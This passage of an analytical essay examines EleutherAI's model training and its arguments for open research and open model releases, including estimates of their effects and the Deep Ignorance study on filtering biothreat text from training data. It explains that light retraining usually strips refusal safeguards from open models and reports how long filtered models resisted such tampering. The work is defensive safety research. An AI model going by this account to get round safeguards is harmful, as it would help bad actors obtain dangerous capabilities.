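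EleutherAI has also kept training models. In June 2025 it announced the Common Pile, a successor to the Pile made only of public-domain and openly licensed text. Copyright complaints had led to takedowns of the original. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, named Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models did about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, both from 2023.

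These models are smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B, but they were not less work to train. The computing needed is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens:

| Models | Parameters × tokens | Relative to GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 20.6 billion × 472 billion | 1 |
| Pythia, 16 final models (2023) | 49.5 billion in total × 300 billion | 1.5 |
| Comma, both models (2025) | 7 billion × 3 trillion in total | 2.2 |

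Comma was a joint project with the University of Toronto, Hugging Face and others, so EleutherAI cannot take credit for all of that. Still, the table suggests that EleutherAI has not stopped training models. It stopped trying to build the largest public model, and now trains models mainly to answer research questions, such as how they learn or whether openly licensed text is good enough to train them on.

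EleutherAI now writes that its focus "broadened" from training and releasing models, which is more accurate than the preface's suggestion that it could leave that job to others. It did shift to interpretability and learning dynamics, and had begun to do so before the preface came out, since the first Pythia models were already public. The shift to alignment was slower and went in a different direction, away from agents that tamper with their rewards and towards the safety of the open models that EleutherAI and others release.

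## Do EleutherAI's reasons for openness hold up?

EleutherAI is open in two ways. It does its research in public, where strangers can watch and join in, and it gives away the resulting models, data and code. A group can do one without the other. BigScience released BLOOM's weights, but according to *EleutherAI*, the 2022 paper on science in the open, it organized the work on a Slack server closed to outsiders.

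The preface mainly defends working in public. It borrows Biderman's comparison to "a research institute with open doors", where anyone can wander in, listen to meetings and speak up. EleutherAI's fullest argument for releasing models is in a 2021 post. Working in public and releasing models need separate treatment because they carry different risks.

### Working in public

In 2022, every channel on the server was open to anyone who joined, except a few for administration and moderation. Members rarely used voice or video calls, so newcomers could search a project's whole history, including the failed experiments and half-formed ideas that researchers seldom publish. When members shared the code for VQGAN-CLIP, others quickly made their own variants. According to *EleutherAI*, some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

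These are members' own anecdotes, and nobody has compared EleutherAI with a similar group that worked in private. EleutherAI also had a practical reason to stay public. In the full retrospective, it calls public research a crucial part of its "impact and marketing strategy".

The 2022 paper acknowledges the drawbacks of openness. Besides the trouble with unreliable volunteers, outsiders could take an idea from the server and publish it without credit, and a richer laboratory could finish the work first. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show that they had the idea first, which didn't always help. They decided that the benefits outweighed these problems. That seems reasonable for people who mainly want the research to exist, though the problems are harder on a newcomer who needs a publication.

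The more serious drawback is that someone might post something dangerous. EleutherAI could think carefully before releasing a model, but it could not screen every conversation as carefully, so it relied on community norms. Norms can discourage people from posting a dangerous idea, but they do little once strangers have read it. Leahy has said that EleutherAI delayed or withheld some discoveries for this reason. He gave no examples, and this approach could only have worked if the people who made the discoveries kept them off the public channels from the start.

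### The 2021 case for releasing models

EleutherAI published *Why Release a Large Language Model?* while it was still trying to replicate GPT-3. The post makes three arguments.

The first reason is that safety researchers need the weights. EleutherAI thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a larger version of existing models, so research on those models could matter a lot later. Interpretability researchers have to see inside a model, and some abilities only appear in large ones. GPT-3 had existed for a while without causing a catastrophe, which suggested that models of its size were safe enough to study.

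Leahy said in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast interview, that training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs orders of magnitude less. EleutherAI could therefore pay for training once on behalf of many researchers who could not afford it. Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that EleutherAI's founders felt the decision to withhold GPT-3 had stifled research on its limitations and biases.

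The second argument is that OpenAI did over 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release by publishing the paper. The paper showed that the method was simple and that it worked, so any well-funded group could then copy it. EleutherAI listed six comparable projects that were already public. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and assumed that nobody could keep the technology away from them.

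The third argument concerns propaganda and other attacks on public discourse. EleutherAI called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop. Because troll farms were already cheap to run, it argued, limiting access to one more tool would leave the public just as easy to fool and make it harder for researchers to develop countermeasures.

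This last argument is sound, but it isn't a strong reason to release a model right away. Even if delay was not a solution, as EleutherAI wrote, it could still have been useful, for example by giving researchers time to work on those countermeasures.

The first two arguments are also in some tension. If almost anyone could build such a model, researchers would hardly need EleutherAI to build it for them. Leahy said in the podcast that when EleutherAI started, only a few dozen people knew how to do it, all of them inside large corporations. Releasing a model saved its users much money and effort, whatever their purpose. The arguments are compatible only if the weights help researchers who couldn't afford to train a model do a lot of good, without helping criminals in the same position do much harm. That was a reasonable assumption for the models of 2021, which were most likely to be misused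 for spam.

### Was openness ever unconditional?

In the 2021 post, EleutherAI said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large" model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what the model might do. Leahy repeated this in the podcast and said that EleutherAI had never held that everything should be public.

Critics of Conjecture have accused Leahy of jumping from one extreme to the other when he founded a company that keeps its research private by default. The 2021 post supports him, since EleutherAI published it before Conjecture existed. He had also decided not to release his own earlier replica of GPT-2, after people worried about AI risk persuaded him that it would set a bad precedent. Conjecture did reverse EleutherAI's default, which was to make research public unless someone had a reason to hold it back.

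EleutherAI's limit of a quadrillion parameters was too high to be very useful. It is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI gave no rule for models in between. Size is also a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model with better training can be more capable than a larger one.

### What did publication change?

EleutherAI did not explain how it arrived at 99%. The closest thing to a test is researcher Ben Cottier's study of how nine GPT-3-like models were developed and published. He estimated how much time or money publishing different parts of a developer's work saved, or would have saved, other developers. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

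| What a developer publishes | Who benefits | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hyperparameters | Anyone replicating a GPT-3-like model | 8% of computing cost | 1% to 20% |
| All hyperparameters | Anyone replicating GPT-3 itself | $440,000 | $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (never released) | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
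| GPT-3's training code (never released) | Meta, for OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it (not available) | EleutherAI, for GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

By these guesses, OpenAI's decision to keep its code private and the lack of a suitable dataset together delayed EleutherAI by about three months, if the delays did not overlap. That is around a fifth of the roughly fourteen months the project took. Secrecy evidently slowed this group of volunteers, but it slowed Meta much less, which fits EleutherAI's view that well-funded groups would reproduce OpenAI's work anyway.

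Cottier also thought that releasing the weights had done little to speed up the leading laboratories. Open models of GPT-3's size arrived around two years after GPT-3, and by then Google and DeepMind had better models. He thought even an earlier release would not have helped them much, because the limits on their progress were computing power and skilled staff. He was 90% confident that training code published this late would speed up the leading developers' future models by no more than a month.

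This is good evidence that EleutherAI did not do much to accelerate the frontier, but it doesn't confirm the 99%. Cottier measured how fast developers could build models, not how much damage people did with them. He also gave no figure for the effect EleutherAI thought mattered most, which was that everyone had learned such models were possible.

His estimates support the argument about research more directly. He expected wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM to at least double the amount of relevant research. He added that paid online access was already good enough for much of the research on how models behave, so the weights mattered most to people who wanted to study a model's internals or retrain it freely.

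### Was it mostly capabilities research?

A member of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks to humanity's future, recalled that Leahy had once applied for money for EleutherAI. The fund turned him down because EleutherAI "sure mostly seemed like capabilities-research", but was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research instead.

That was a fair description of the early work. EleutherAI justified its releases by the safety research they would allow, but was slow to do that research itself. In October 2022, more than two years after the server opened, *EleutherAI* still listed its interpretability work as unpublished. In the full retrospective, EleutherAI acknowledges that it was poorly placed to do alignment research other than interpretability because so many alignment researchers had left. The server did host alignment discussions and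 reading groups throughout, and interpretability researchers elsewhere used GPT-Neo and GPT-J.

Biderman answered the criticism by pointing to Open Philanthropy's later grant for interpretability. The grant shows that EleutherAI had changed, but it hardly refutes the fund member, who had said that alignment work by these people would be worth funding.

Someone who had interviewed Leahy for three hours tried to add up the good and the harm. The unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means as bad as that. Each range was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value:

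| Effect of EleutherAI | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Getting researchers interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Harm from models that it might help release later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Getting machine learning researchers interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Getting alignment researchers interested in systems like today's | 0.1 | 0.5 |
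| Giving both groups a place to talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

The interviewer concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good", with an 80% chance that the total of its eight effects was between −1 and 3.275. The interviewer admitted that probabilities don't add up like this. The total reaches −1 if all eight effects are at their low ends. If the effects are independent, some will usually turn out better than expected when others turn out worse, so the 80% range should be narrower.

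For independent, bell-shaped uncertainties, the correct method is to square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

The middle of the total is about 1.14, so the 80% range would be 1.14 ± 0.84, or roughly 0.3 to 2.0. The original range would then have over a 99% chance of containing the total, not 80%. It would be a correct 80% range only if all the effects rose and fell together.

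The correction makes EleutherAI look better, but the numbers are still one person's guesses. The midpoints of the top four rows, which cover the models, the data and the interest in scaling, add up to −0.96, while those of the bottom four, which cover people and conversations, add up to 2.1. By these estimates, the releases did about as much harm as the GPT-3 paper, and the good done by the community outweighed it. The effects of the releases and the community are hard to separate, though, since many people came to the server because EleutherAI was building models.

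How much any of this matters depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. She argued against a global pause in AI development, putting the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if one were successfully enforced. She was not discussing model releases there, but anyone who shares those views has less reason to worry that open models will bring uncontrollable AI sooner, and more reason to worry about a few organizations controlling the technology. They could still worry about misuse.

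### Deep Ignorance

Misuse became the harder problem as open models improved. The blog post *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) defends almost every open release up to that time, on the condition that open models stay well behind those of the leading laboratories.

By 2025 the gap had narrowed to six to twelve months, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

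Developers usually make a model safer after training it, by teaching it to refuse harmful requests or by suppressing its dangerous knowledge. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also monitor how people use it. Neither approach protects an open model well, because a little retraining usually undoes the safeguards and the developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers. Biderman's idea was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training text.

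The researchers built a two-stage filter. A quick search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which caught about 8% of the main training text. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the check and removed every flagged document.

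They then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design as the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options.

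On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on general tests did not drop. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

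O'Brien and colleagues are clear about the limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination that they tested withstood retraining and supplied information together.
- In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The researchers hope that attackers would struggle to get good enough data, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, but they did not test this.
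- The models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and a multiple-choice test does not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text.

*Deep Ignorance* is still the most useful thing EleutherAI has done for its case for openness. In 2021, EleutherAI called attempts to keep the technology from bad actors futile. With *Deep Ignorance*, it tried to keep one dangerous part from them and release the rest.

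### Releasing models in 2026

The 2021 argument depended on a few well-funded actors causing nearly all the harm. Biological weapons fit that assumption poorly, because the fear is that a model will help amateurs who could never have trained one. According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, open models that gave amateurs significant help would cause many deaths in expectation.

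Hacking raises a similar worry. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open models itself, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. That model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The company says it is uncertain whether open models with such skills would help attackers or defenders more.

Biderman is more confident. In August 2026 she said on a podcast that she saw no reason to think wide access to AI would favour attackers in the long run, according to *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), a collection of quotations. She added that giving defenders access had been shown to improve security on average. She may well be right, but there may still be a dangerous period when attackers can use a new model against systems not yet patched.

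She also said that nobody should be developing frontier models if the only goal were to make the world as safe as possible. Her position therefore makes more sense as a view about who should have the technology once companies are building it anyway than as a claim that openness is the safest possible option.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing models in stages. A developer would test a model, then offer it through a monitored service or to vetted defenders, and widen access as far as the evidence allowed at each step. This is a better rule than EleutherAI's quadrillion-parameter threshold, because it depends on what a model can do and how well prepared everyone else is, and it takes into account that nobody can recall published weights.

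However, comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models has a weakness. Each decision to release can be reasonable, but every release raises the level of risk that the next developer compares its model with. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. EleutherAI reasoned in much the same way in 2021, when it pointed out that GPT-3 already existed. Thinking Machines says that this comparison is not sufficient, and it also looked at whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

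Better safeguards would make these decisions easier, and working in public has a clear advantage in developing them. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and argues that researchers will need openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its code, models and failed experiments, but withheld the text it had filtered out.
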